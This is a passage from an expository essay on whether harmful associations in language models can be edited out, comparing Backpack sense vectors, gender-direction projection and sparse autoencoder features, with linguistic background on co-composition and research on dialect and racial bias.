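In the animal and meat pattern, each meaning still belongs to a word, so an editor can look for it among that word's sense vectors. Other meanings seem to belong only to a phrase. Baking a potato heats a potato that already exists, but baking a cake creates the cake, although neither "bake" nor "cake" means "create". If harmful associations arise in the same way, an editor may find no single vector that contains them.

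### Baking a cake and baking a potato

One way to explain the difference is to give "bake" two entries in the lexicon, one for changing a thing's state and one for creating it. Pustejovsky, in *The Generative Lexicon* (1991), argued for a single entry, in which "bake" just names a process. The rest comes from the noun. He proposed that a noun's entry covers four aspects of a thing: its parts, what distinguishes it from other things, its purpose, and how it comes about. Cakes come about by baking and potatoes don't. In a slightly simplified notation, "John baked a cake" then means

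$$\exists e_1, e_2, x\,[\text{create}(e_1, e_2) \wedge \text{bake}(e_1) \wedge \text{agent}(e_1, \text{John}) \wedge \text{object}(e_1, x) \wedge \text{cake}(e_2) \wedge \text{object}(e_2, x)]$$

In "John baked a cake", John carries out a baking $e_1$, which creates a state $e_2$ of something being a cake. "John baked a potato" describes only the baking. The noun's contribution also depends on the verb. In "Mary grew the potato", the potato comes into existence, because potatoes are produced by growing.

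In co-composition, a verb and its argument jointly create a meaning. The main attraction of this idea is that it keeps the lexicon small. Without it, "hammer" would need a second sense for "hammer the metal flat", "wipe" would need one for "wipe the table clean", and so would many other verbs. In a later book, Pustejovsky (1995) made this a general theory in which a core set of senses generates a larger set when words combine. That would also explain how people understand uses of a word they have never met.

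Co-composition is easy to confuse with two other processes:

| Process | Example | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a listed sense | the bank of the river | One of the stored meanings of "bank" |
| Coercion | begin a novel | The verb needs an event, so the listener supplies one, such as reading |
| Co-composition | bake a cake | The verb and the noun together |

Coercion resolves a mismatch between a verb and its object. In "begin a novel", the verb needs an event as its object and a novel isn't one, so the listener has to infer something people do with novels. "Bake a cake" has no such mismatch, since a cake is the kind of thing one can put in an oven.

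On this account, "bake a pizza" should describe creating a pizza, because pizzas are made by baking. But a person who puts a frozen pizza in the oven is only heating it. The right reading depends on the particular pizza, so the entry for "pizza" cannot determine it.

### Whether words have meanings with parts

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore rejected the whole project in "The Emptiness of the Lexicon" (1998). On their view, the entry for a word contains almost nothing beyond what the word refers to, so it is a fact about cakes that they come from ovens, not part of the meaning of "cake". According to Pustejovsky's *Type Theory and Lexical Decomposition*, they claimed that splitting meanings into parts has no support and leads to holism, where the meaning of each word depends on everything else a person believes. If "made by baking" belongs to the meaning of "cake", it is hard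 to say why "eaten at birthdays" doesn't.

In *Generativity and Explanation in Semantics* (2001), Pustejovsky replied that Fodor and Lepore had misread his theory and that their approach was unconstructive. His framework at least tries to explain how words change meaning with context and how new senses arise. He later added that most linguists assume that word meanings have some internal structure, including Fodor and Lepore, who seem to accept that the language of thought works like first-order logic.

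This reply counts against a lexicon that is literally empty, but it doesn't show that "made by baking" is in the entry for "cake". The disagreement continued after this exchange. *On the nature of the lexicon* places Pustejovsky's theory among the "rich meanings" approaches, which it contrasts with the view that word meanings basically just denote things.

A language model does not separate the meaning of a word from facts about the world, since both help it predict text, so holism is not much of an objection to storing "oven" in a vector of "cake". But the dispute may affect what an editor can change. If "bake" has two stored senses, a Backpack might have a vector for each, and the editor could shrink the one for creating. If people instead construct the creative sense when they interpret a phrase, the model may do the same, and the editor would have no separate vector for that sense to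 shrink.

### Reading times for "began the memo"

Psychologists have tested coercion by timing readers. *Processing of Complement Coercion With Aspectual Verbs in Mandarin Chinese* describes an experiment by McElree and colleagues in which people read sentences like "The secretary began the memo before the annual sales conference". Other versions replaced "began" with "typed", which is what one expects a secretary to do with a memo, or "read", which is plausible but less expected. Readers took longer over "the memo" after "began" than after "typed" or "read". The difference from "read" makes it less likely that readers slow down merely because the activity is unusual. Kuperberg and colleagues found a matching difference in the brain's electrical response to the noun.

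In *Complement Coercion*, Zarcone, McRae and colleagues (2017) used German, where the verb can come after its object, to measure reading times at the verb when readers already knew the subject and object. They varied whether the object was an event or a thing and how typical it was for the subject, and report joint effects of these two factors. For example, "author" and "book" together suggest writing before any verb appears.

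Coercion therefore seems to take readers some effort, but this is poor evidence for co-composition. The sentences that slow readers down contain a mismatch, which "bake a cake" doesn't. Readers may also slow down only because "began" leads them to expect a word for an event and "memo" surprises them. A model that predicts words would likewise give "memo" a low probability, without constructing any event.

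### What a weighted sum can reach

Skianis and colleagues proved two propositions about what a weighted sum of sense vectors can express.

An ordinary Backpack's weights only let it average the vectors that the words in the text have at each sense index, so the result can lie anywhere between those vectors but not beyond them. A differential Backpack subtracts one set of weights from another. Its weights at an index add up to $1 - \lambda$, and the negative ones can total as much as $\lambda$ in magnitude, so the result can lie beyond the vectors. Representing "finance, and not river" requires this subtraction, although an ordinary Backpack can represent "mostly finance, partly river".

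The second proposition says how large the error is when the model has only one sense vector per word. Take two words with the vectors $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Each word alone should give its own vector, and the two together should give

$$1.5\,u - 0.5\,v = (1.5, -0.5).$$

An ordinary Backpack can only produce $\alpha u + (1 - \alpha)v$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so its squared error is

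$$(1.5 - \alpha)^2 + (-0.5 - (1 - \alpha))^2 = 2(1.5 - \alpha)^2.$$

The best choice is $\alpha = 1$, which gives the second word no weight and leaves an error of 0.5. In general, if the target is $(1+s)u - sv$, the error is at least $2s^2$.

A differential Backpack with $\lambda = 1/3$ has no error. A word on its own gets a weight of 2/3, so the model stores $1.5u$ and $1.5v$ to produce $u$ and $v$ for the single words. When both words are present, it gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1/3, and the sum is $1.5u - 0.5v$.

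This advantage depends on having only one vector per word. With two, an ordinary Backpack can store $1.5u$ and $-0.5u$ for the first word, and $1.5v$ and $-0.5v$ for the second. Each word alone still gives the right answer, because $1.5u - 0.5u = u$. For the pair, the model adds the first word's first vector to the second word's second vector, which gives $1.5u - 0.5v$ again because the second vector is already negative.

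Skianis and colleagues trained small models on this task with six made-up words and measured the squared error on pairs:

| Sense vectors per word | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Backpack | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Differential Backpack | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

With one vector, the error is 0.275 instead of 0.5 because the models could fit the pairs better by getting the single words slightly wrong. With two vectors, an exact solution exists, but training didn't find it. With sixteen, the usual number, both models solve the task.

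Signed weights must also help on real text in some way other than this kind of subtraction. They lowered perplexity by 5.0% with 16 vectors per word and by 3.8% with four, whereas the proposition suggests a larger reduction with four.

### Whether the sum is rich enough for language

Hewitt and colleagues answered the objection that adding vectors can't handle things like negation by arguing that a strong enough weighting network could recognise the negation and adjust the weights to match, provided the words in the text supply the sense vectors it needs. If there are as many independent sense vectors as each vector has entries, the network could use them as a basis and build any vector from them. But they said they did not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers.

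With 768 entries and 16 sense vectors per token, a text needs at least 48 tokens to supply a basis, and many sentences are shorter than that. Building any vector from a basis also takes weights of any size and sign, which an ordinary Backpack doesn't have. Since its weights at each index average the available vectors, the logit of a word $w$ has a ceiling:

$$z_w \le \sum_{\ell} \max_j \big(E_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

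The ceiling is the sum, over all indices, of the highest score that any word in the text gives to $w$ at that index. A combination of words can't promote "frosting" more strongly than that, but it can still make "frosting" the most likely next word by lowering the scores of the alternatives. With sixteen vectors per word, the ceiling may also be so high that it rarely matters.

The best evidence that a linear sum is enough comes from adding a non-linear layer after it. If words often combined in ways that a sum can't express, this layer should help a lot. In a differential Backpack, it lowered perplexity from 23.52 to 23.09, which closed 18% of the gap to a Transformer with the same number of parameters. It did not improve the model's correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, which was 0.495 without the layer and 0.485 with it, compared with 0.488 for the Transformer and 0.372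 for an ordinary Backpack. At 350 million parameters, however, the Transformer was ahead of the differential Backpack, by 0.572 to 0.539.

An average gain of 0.43 points doesn't rule out large errors on a few phrases. The gain corresponds to a drop of about 0.018 in the average $-\log p$. If the whole gain came from one token in a hundred, each of those tokens would become about six times as likely. Testing the models on phrases like "bake a cake" would show whether that happens.

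### How an association can survive in the weights

A model may express the meaning of a combination of words well and still be hard to edit. A sense edit changes only the sense vectors, and the more the model relies on the weights to combine words, the less those vectors determine its behaviour.

Hewitt and colleagues locate the bias of "The CEO believes that" in the word "CEO", because replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preferred pronoun. The replacement shows that the word causes the bias, but it changes both the sense vectors in the text and the input to the Transformer that computes their weights. The Transformer may therefore weight every other word differently. Removing the gendered vector of "nurse" changes only the sense vectors, so part of the association could survive through the weights on words such as "said" and "that".

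That is an inference from the architecture. It could explain the bias left over in the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues and of Skianis and colleagues, but two other explanations fit equally well. The remaining vectors of the profession noun may carry some of the bias, and the other words in the sentence may make one pronoun more likely whatever the profession. Chen and Kim's experiment on plurals, which copied the weights from one sentence into another, gives the inference some independent support.

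The same trick would measure the indirect route for gender. A researcher would run the model on "The nurse said that" and "The person said that", save both sets of weights, and compute the prediction for every pairing of sense vectors and weights. As an invented example, the logit of "she" minus that of "he" might be:

| | Weights from the "nurse" text | Weights from the "person" text |
|---|---|---|
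| Sense vectors of "nurse" | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Sense vectors of "person" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, "nurse" can affect the scores only through the weights. The difference of 0.5 between the row's two entries is the effect of this indirect route. A score of 0.6 still makes "she" 1.8 times as likely as "he", so by the factor-of-1.5 standard, even a perfect edit to the vectors of "nurse" would leave this text biased.

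A cruder check, which needs no neutral word, is to remove all sixteen sense vectors of each profession noun and measure the pronoun preference again. If the preference still differs between "nurse" and "mechanic" in otherwise identical sentences, the difference can only come from the weights.

If the indirect route turned out to have a large effect, an editor could change the vectors of "said", but that would affect every sentence containing "said". Changing the ordinary vector of "nurse", which the Transformer reads, would be more targeted, but the edit would no longer be guaranteed to push in the same direction in every text.

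### Stereotypes of a combination

A stereotype can attach to people who belong to two groups at once without attaching to either group separately. Folk tales have a great many witches who are old women, but few who are old men or young women. Suppose a model completes "The old woman is a" and three similar texts, and gives "witch" these invented scores relative to a neutral word:

| | man | woman |
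|---|---|---|
| young | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| old | 0.5 | 3.0 |

If the effects of age and gender simply added up, "old woman" would score $0.5 + 0.7 - 0.2 = 1.0$. Its actual score is 2.0 higher, and that difference comes from the combination of the two.

In a Backpack, that extra 2.0 has to come from the weights, because "woman" has the same sense vectors after "old" as after "young". The Transformer can change only the weight it gives to each of these vectors and to those of the surrounding words. If the weights were the same in all four texts, the score would be a number for the adjective plus a number for the noun plus a constant, and there would be no extra 2.0.

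In some hostile remarks, every word is harmless on its own. "Why don't you go back to where you came from?" is an insult when someone says it to an immigrant, but reasonable advice to a lost hiker. A language model writes the sentence one word at a time, and no single step is offensive. Making "came" less likely after "go back to where you" would make both the insult and the advice rarer. To distinguish the two uses, the edit would have to act on a vector that gets more weight when the text is about immigrants.

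### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-measured harm of this kind is prejudice against people for how they write. Sociolinguists study similar prejudice against speakers with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. To test a language model, researchers show it a tweet in African American English or one with the same intent in standard American English, and ask for a trait that describes the author, without any mention of race in the text.

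According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues used this method in 2024 and found that models described African Americans comparatively favourably when a text named their race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. This training seems to have made what the models wrote about a named group more favourable without removing the underlying association.

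Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models for housing-related judgements and compared standard American English with three other varieties. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives. Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall, and each dialect attracted its own set of stereotypes, so the models were not just penalizing all non-standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matched tweets on a scale, either separately or together, and found that the bias was stronger when they rated them together. Tests that present one text at a time may therefore understate the problem.

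*Dialect vs Demographics* also points to causes at several stages of training. Filters remove so much African American English from the training data that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a model's answers during later training, often give mainstream English higher scores.

The models in these tests were not Backpacks, but the results show a problem that someone editing sense vectors would face. Some features of a dialect are words, which have sense vectors, but others are arrangements of ordinary words, as in "he be working", where "be" marks a habitual action. In "she nice", the feature is the absence of "is", and a missing word has no vectors to edit. A Backpack's Transformer could still detect these features and adjust the weights of the words that follow. If the text continues with "The person who wrote this is", a negative adjective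 might get its score from the vectors of "person" and "is", words that also appear in descriptions of everyone else.

### Whether several vectors together can do what one cannot

The argument that word combinations limit sense edits is based on the premise that some harmful associations belong to those combinations. The evidence for this is strong for dialect prejudice, at least in Transformers. A 170-million-parameter Backpack may be too weak to have learned the same prejudice, so someone would have to test one for it.

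The next premise is that anything specific to a combination of words comes from the weights, because each word has the same sense vectors everywhere. The arithmetic above shows that this holds exactly for stereotypes like that of the old woman. Another premise is that sense edits don't change how the weights are computed, which is true of scaling, projection and fine-tuning as researchers have used them. The conclusion is that sense edits cannot remove these associations without also changing the effects of the words when they are used separately.

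That last step doesn't follow, because an editor can change two vectors in opposite directions, as with "rock". Suppose two sense vectors of "woman" have weights of 0.3 and 0.1 after "old", and 0.2 each after "young". An editor lowers the first vector's score for "witch" by 6 and raises the second's by 6. After "old", the score changes by

$$0.3 \times (-6) + 0.1 \times 6 = -1.2,$$

and after "young" the two changes cancel. The edit has reached the combination and left "young woman" alone, although it only touched the vectors of one word.

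Fine-tuning could find such a solution automatically. The method that Hewitt and colleagues published in 2024 can train the vectors of several words together. Encouragingly, its largest gain was on verb forms, even though the weights carry much of the information about grammatical number. But the training also made the model worse at predicting sensible sentences with the same nouns and verbs.

Large changes that are supposed to cancel can be expected to cause damage of this sort. In the example, a score has to move by 6 in each direction to achieve a change of 1.2, because the weights differ so little between the two texts. In a third text, where the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, the same edit would raise the score of "witch" by 1.2 and make the word about 3.3 times as likely. The number of texts an editor can get right in this way is also limited. "Woman" has sixteen sense vectors, so the editor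 has sixteen numbers to adjust for any one predicted word, and can choose the change exactly in at most sixteen texts whose patterns of weights are independent of one another. Editing neighbouring words as well gives the editor more numbers to adjust, but also affects all the other texts that contain those words.

The 2024 method's penalty protects only ordinary text, where "witch" hardly ever follows "young woman is a". To protect the separate words in such cases, an editor would have to add "young woman" and "old man" to the training set as examples where nothing should change, and keep other sentences with these phrases for testing.

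For dialect, the natural training examples are the matched tweets, and the goal is for the model to describe both authors alike. The result would depend on which vectors the method selects. If they belong to words typical of the dialect, the edit would stay fairly specific but would not affect sentences like "she nice". If they belong to "person" and "is", the edit could affect those sentences too, but only to the extent that the weights on these common words differ between the two dialects.

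## Whether other units of editing avoid these limits

Sense vectors can only be edited through particular words. An editor must correct "nurse", "nurses" and "midwife" one at a time, and has no word to correct when the sign of a dialect is a missing "is". Researchers have also edited models in other ways. One approach adds sense vectors to an existing model, another removes a direction that represents an attribute such as gender from a model's internal vectors, and a third turns down features found by a sparse autoencoder. All three work on ordinary Transformers, so none requires training a Backpack from scratch.

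### Adding sense vectors to an existing model

Cruz and Aji first tried to convert SmolLM2, a Transformer with 360 million parameters, into a Backpack. They tried further training, teaching the Backpack to imitate the original model, and doing the same with the original network frozen so that only the new sense parts could change. They then tried a different design, ACROS, which adds sense vectors alongside the original network.

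| Version | Perplexity | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, further training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, imitation | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| Converted, imitation with frozen network | 236.9 | 12.5% |
| Sense vectors added alongside (ACROS) | 25.1 | 31.8% |

Freezing the network did not prevent the damage, so overwritten knowledge can't be the main cause. Cruz and Aji blame the weighted sum. The original model's final vectors have 960 entries, and their 32 most important directions capture only 84.9% of their variation. Capturing 95% takes 287 directions, far more than the number of sense vectors a word usually has. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove their explanation, because each text supplies different sense vectors. Backpacks trained from scratch also predict only moderately worse than Transformers, so the difficulty seems to come from converting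 an existing network to use the sum.

ACROS avoids this by keeping the original path. If $B$ is the original model's final vector and $M$ is a weighted sum of 32 sense vectors per token, the model computes its logits from

$$H = B + gM,$$

where $g$ is a single learned number that starts at zero. Training changes only $g$ and the new sense parts.

The added senses carry a fair amount of information about meaning. To identify a word's meaning in a sentence, Cruz and Aji compared how strongly the word activated each of the 32 senses with the activations for each WordNet definition, such as "bank: a financial institution". On 7,253 test cases this scored 64.95, against 63.75 when they used the original model's 960-number vectors instead. But always choosing the first meaning in WordNet, which ignores the sentence, scores 65.2. An editor who relied on these activations to confine an edit to one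 meaning of a word would pick the wrong meaning about a third of the time.

Cruz and Aji also tested whether strengthening a sense makes suitable synonyms more likely, such as "story" and "piece" for "article". Over 5,161 cases, a 20% boost to the best sense raised the synonyms' log probability by 0.0016 on average, which is an increase of about 0.16% in probability. Changing the original model's vectors directly had 6.2 times the effect but caused 31 times the KL divergence. Cruz and Aji take this as evidence that the sense edits are more precise.

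I don't think the averages support that. For changes this small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, and 6.2 squared is about 38. A direct edit scaled down to match the sense edit's effect should therefore disturb the other predictions about as little. The sense edits seem to do little damage mainly because their effect is small. The effect was even smaller (0.0009) in a version with 1.7 billion parameters, perhaps because a better model leaves less for the added senses to contribute.

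The bigger obstacle is that the original path still contains the harmful association. Suppose $B$ alone favours "she" over "he" by 2.0 after "the nurse said that", and the added senses contribute another 0.1. Deleting every added sense of "nurse" would only reduce the difference from 2.1 to 2.0. To reduce it further, the editor would have to write an opposing preference into the new vectors, and as in a Backpack, no single strength would suit every text. Cruz and Aji warn that the added senses can encode stereotypes, but they did not test bias removal.

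### Removing the gender direction from word vectors

Another approach is to remove gender from many words at once. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction in word2vec vectors from pairs such as "he" and "she", and set the component along it to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this edit mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly female and the 500 most strongly male, and had an algorithm sort the edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

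An invented example shows why. Give each word two numbers, the first for gender and the second for how much the job involves dealing with people:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 5) | (0, 5) |
| receptionist | (2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| carpenter | (−2, −4) | (0, −4) |
| mechanic | (−3, −5) | (0, −5) |

The second number still separates the two groups perfectly. Any program that uses these vectors can learn to treat the groups differently, even without a gender direction.

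Projection in a Backpack has the same weakness, although it works exactly on the pronouns. Because the logits are linear, removing the difference between "he" and "she" from all the sense vectors of "nurse" stops those vectors from favouring either pronoun, but they can still promote "gentle" and "caring".

### Neutralizing race and gender in hiring decisions

Removing a direction can work much better when the edit covers a whole network. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used language models to select job applicants for interviews, based on real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate prevented bias. But when the prompt also described the company or included an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points,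 in favour of Black and female candidates.

For each layer, Karvonen and Marks computed the average internal vector for each group and took the difference as the direction $u$. They then changed every internal vector $v$, at every token and layer, to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is halfway between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the edit puts everyone at 3. Gender and race each had their own direction.

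In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, and they carried over to real résumés. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. A sense edit would have required somebody to think of each college in advance. Editing the directions lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

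Hiring suits this method because gender should make no difference to the decision. The same edit would be harmful in a question about the military draft or a story about a king. *GKnow* (2026) examined how much a model's stereotypes and its knowledge of factual gender rely on the same neurons. Switching off the neurons that responded only to stereotypes did not change the model's final predictions, which suggests that the more influential neurons are involved in both. Karvonen and Marks limit their claim to decisions, so an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

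### Fair answers and biased internal vectors

The hiring result does not hold everywhere. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) projected a gender direction out of the five most gender-sensitive layers of two Qwen models used to make recommendations. Its measure of internal bias fell by a factor of three to eight, but the bias in the recommendations rose in every condition.

Two differences in method might explain the conflict. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, whereas after an edit to only five layers, the other layers can still reconstruct gender. They also moved the vectors to a midpoint, after finding that setting the component to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. Neither study tested these explanations directly. An edit in the middle of a Transformer can also backfire because later layers process the result non-linearly. An ordinary Backpack avoids this risk because it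 uses a linear sum.

Internal vectors can also be biased when a model's answers are not. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise" direction by contrasting statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by novices. They asked three models work-related questions while varying how the user described themselves. Race and gender affected the internal expertise score but hardly changed the reading level of the answers.

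However, the score can affect decisions. In a hiring task, when Fuentes and Mueller pushed the smallest model's vectors along the expertise direction, the model accepted 74.6% of candidates, compared with 49.6% normally and 24.8% when they pushed the other way. An association that makes no difference in one task may matter in another. Editors should also check for other biases after an edit, because reducing one kind may worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) argues that this can happen, and tests edits aimed at a single kind of bias on StereoSet examples about race, gender, religion and profession.

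### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

To remove a direction, an editor has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that approximates an internal vector $x$ of a language model by a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature. Its activation $f_i(x)$ is never negative, and it is usually zero because training penalizes activity as well as approximation errors. To remove a feature, an editor sets its activation to zero and passes the resulting vector to the next layer.

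The formula resembles a Backpack's sum, but features belong to the whole model instead of to individual words. One feature can be active on "nurse", "midwife" and words the editor never considered. Its activation also depends on context, so a feature could in principle represent one sense of a word and not another.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). They used 1,112 pairs of texts from the Word-in-Context test. The texts in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both texts. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the most active feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about the space between someone's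 teeth, a different feature was most active, and it promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

Larger autoencoders did better, but only up to about 49,000 features, 64 times the length of GPT-2's internal vectors. Two newer designs, intended to approximate the vectors better with fewer active features, did worse than the original design. So a closer approximation doesn't guarantee features that match word senses. The test is imperfect, because the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Features that activated at random would also score very well at separating different meanings, though they would fail on pairs with the same meaning.

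### The number of features depends on the autoencoder

The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has, and the choice affects what those features represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close match in an autoencoder half the size, which had missed some information altogether.

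Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their features are often combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. The penalty on activity favours the larger set because only one feature is active instead of two.

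Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features to see whether this happens in practice. It broke each feature into about four parts on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. They recommend choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task. Kilgarriff similarly thought that word senses exist only relative to a task.

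Combined features could help with stereotypes that arise from combinations of words. If a large autoencoder has a feature for old women, an editor could weaken its link with witches without affecting young women or old men. But the same feature would undermine a broader edit. Turning down a general "woman" feature could miss old women completely, because the model represents them with a different feature.

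*A is for Absorption* (2024) found a related problem when identifying a word's first letter, a task with clear answers. Some features seem to represent all words that begin with a certain letter, but stay inactive on a few of them because another feature already carries that information. Better settings reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the same way, a "female" feature might stay inactive on "nurse" because a feature for nurses already includes the association. Turning down the "female" feature would then leave the stereotype in place.

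Even counting the features that represent one concept requires a convention. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the usual test treats a concept as split if adding another feature improves its detection by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is a choice, as is the number of senses a dictionary lists for a word.

### Choosing which features to change

A feature that is active on a concept does not guarantee control over that concept. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a model toward a chosen concept and found that simple methods such as prompting outperformed sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes most of the gap to researchers choosing features by the texts that activate them. Choosing features by their effect on the model's output worked much better.

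Later work supports this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select features and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the highest-scoring features was not the best choice, and that related features, into which a concept may have split, can also be useful. So the original AxBench result reflects how researchers selected features more than it reflects the features themselves. The improved methods still need somebody to specify the desired behaviour, as sense fine-tuning does.

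That is easy for some biases. *SteerRM* (2026) deals with reward models that prefer certain formatting. It generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, identifies the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them. Race and gender are harder because they are connected with so much else.

### Race features in medical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried to remove racial bias from two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoder features. They looked for features that predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes. The most predictive feature in each model was active on "African American", as expected, but also on references to cocaine. In the smaller model, it was also active on references to incarceration and gunshot wounds.

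Strengthening this feature increased the share of patients the models classified as likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The features were therefore useful for discovering a harmful association that never appeared in the models' written explanations.

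To test removal, Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | Unedited | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing one feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. But removing features had little effect when the models assessed realistic cases. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models each case twice, once with a Black patient and once with a white one, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. They removed seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one. The racial gap stayed the same in three of five tests and shrank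 slightly in the other two, by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18 on the logit scale. An instruction to ignore race reduced the gap in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, race is more dispersed and more entangled with medical concepts. If so, removing more features would also remove information a doctor needs. Editing five layers at once did not help. Karvonen and Marks succeeded with realistic résumés by removing whole directions from every layer. But the two studies differ in task as well as method, so they don't show that removing directions works better than removing features.

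Tracing a bias to features can also fail at the outset. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied mortgage decisions on applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white people. The decisions were fair, but the internal vectors still differed by race, and sparse autoencoders could not attribute the difference to specific features.

### Limits that belong to words and limits that recur

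The methods fail in different places:

| Unit | Reaches words nobody listed | Leaves texts without the edited word alone | Where the association can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense vector | No | Yes | Contextualization weights and other words |
| Added sense vector | No | Yes | The original path |
| Direction | Yes | No | Other directions and unedited layers |
| Autoencoder feature | Often | No | Other features and whatever the autoencoder misses |

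Some limits are specific to word-level units. A direction or feature can cover "Burma" and "Myanmar" together, so an editor doesn't have to find every name for the same thing or every word in a regular pattern. A direction or feature can also respond to a combination of words, or to the absence of a word, such as the missing "is" in "she nice". An edit inside the Transformer can change how later layers process the text, which a sense edit in a Backpack cannot do within a single prediction.

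Other limits recur with every unit. The part that carries a harmful association may also carry information that the editor wants to keep, as with "professional" in the gendered vector of "nurse" and the medical information in the race feature. The association may be spread over several parts, so removing one has little effect. Meaning also has no natural number of parts. People chose the level of detail at which sixteen sense vectors, 49,152 features or the entries in a dictionary divide it.

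Editors also have to decide which uses of a word are harmful, whatever unit they edit. Even full fine-tuning, which has no discrete units, needs examples of what should change, and editors can disagree about those examples as they can about the uses of "handbag".

Editing a sense vector has a narrower reach than editing a gender direction, but its effects are easier to predict. An editor can calculate how a change to a sense vector of "nurse" in a Backpack will alter any single prediction, whereas an edit to a gender direction can affect every text in ways the editor can only discover by testing.
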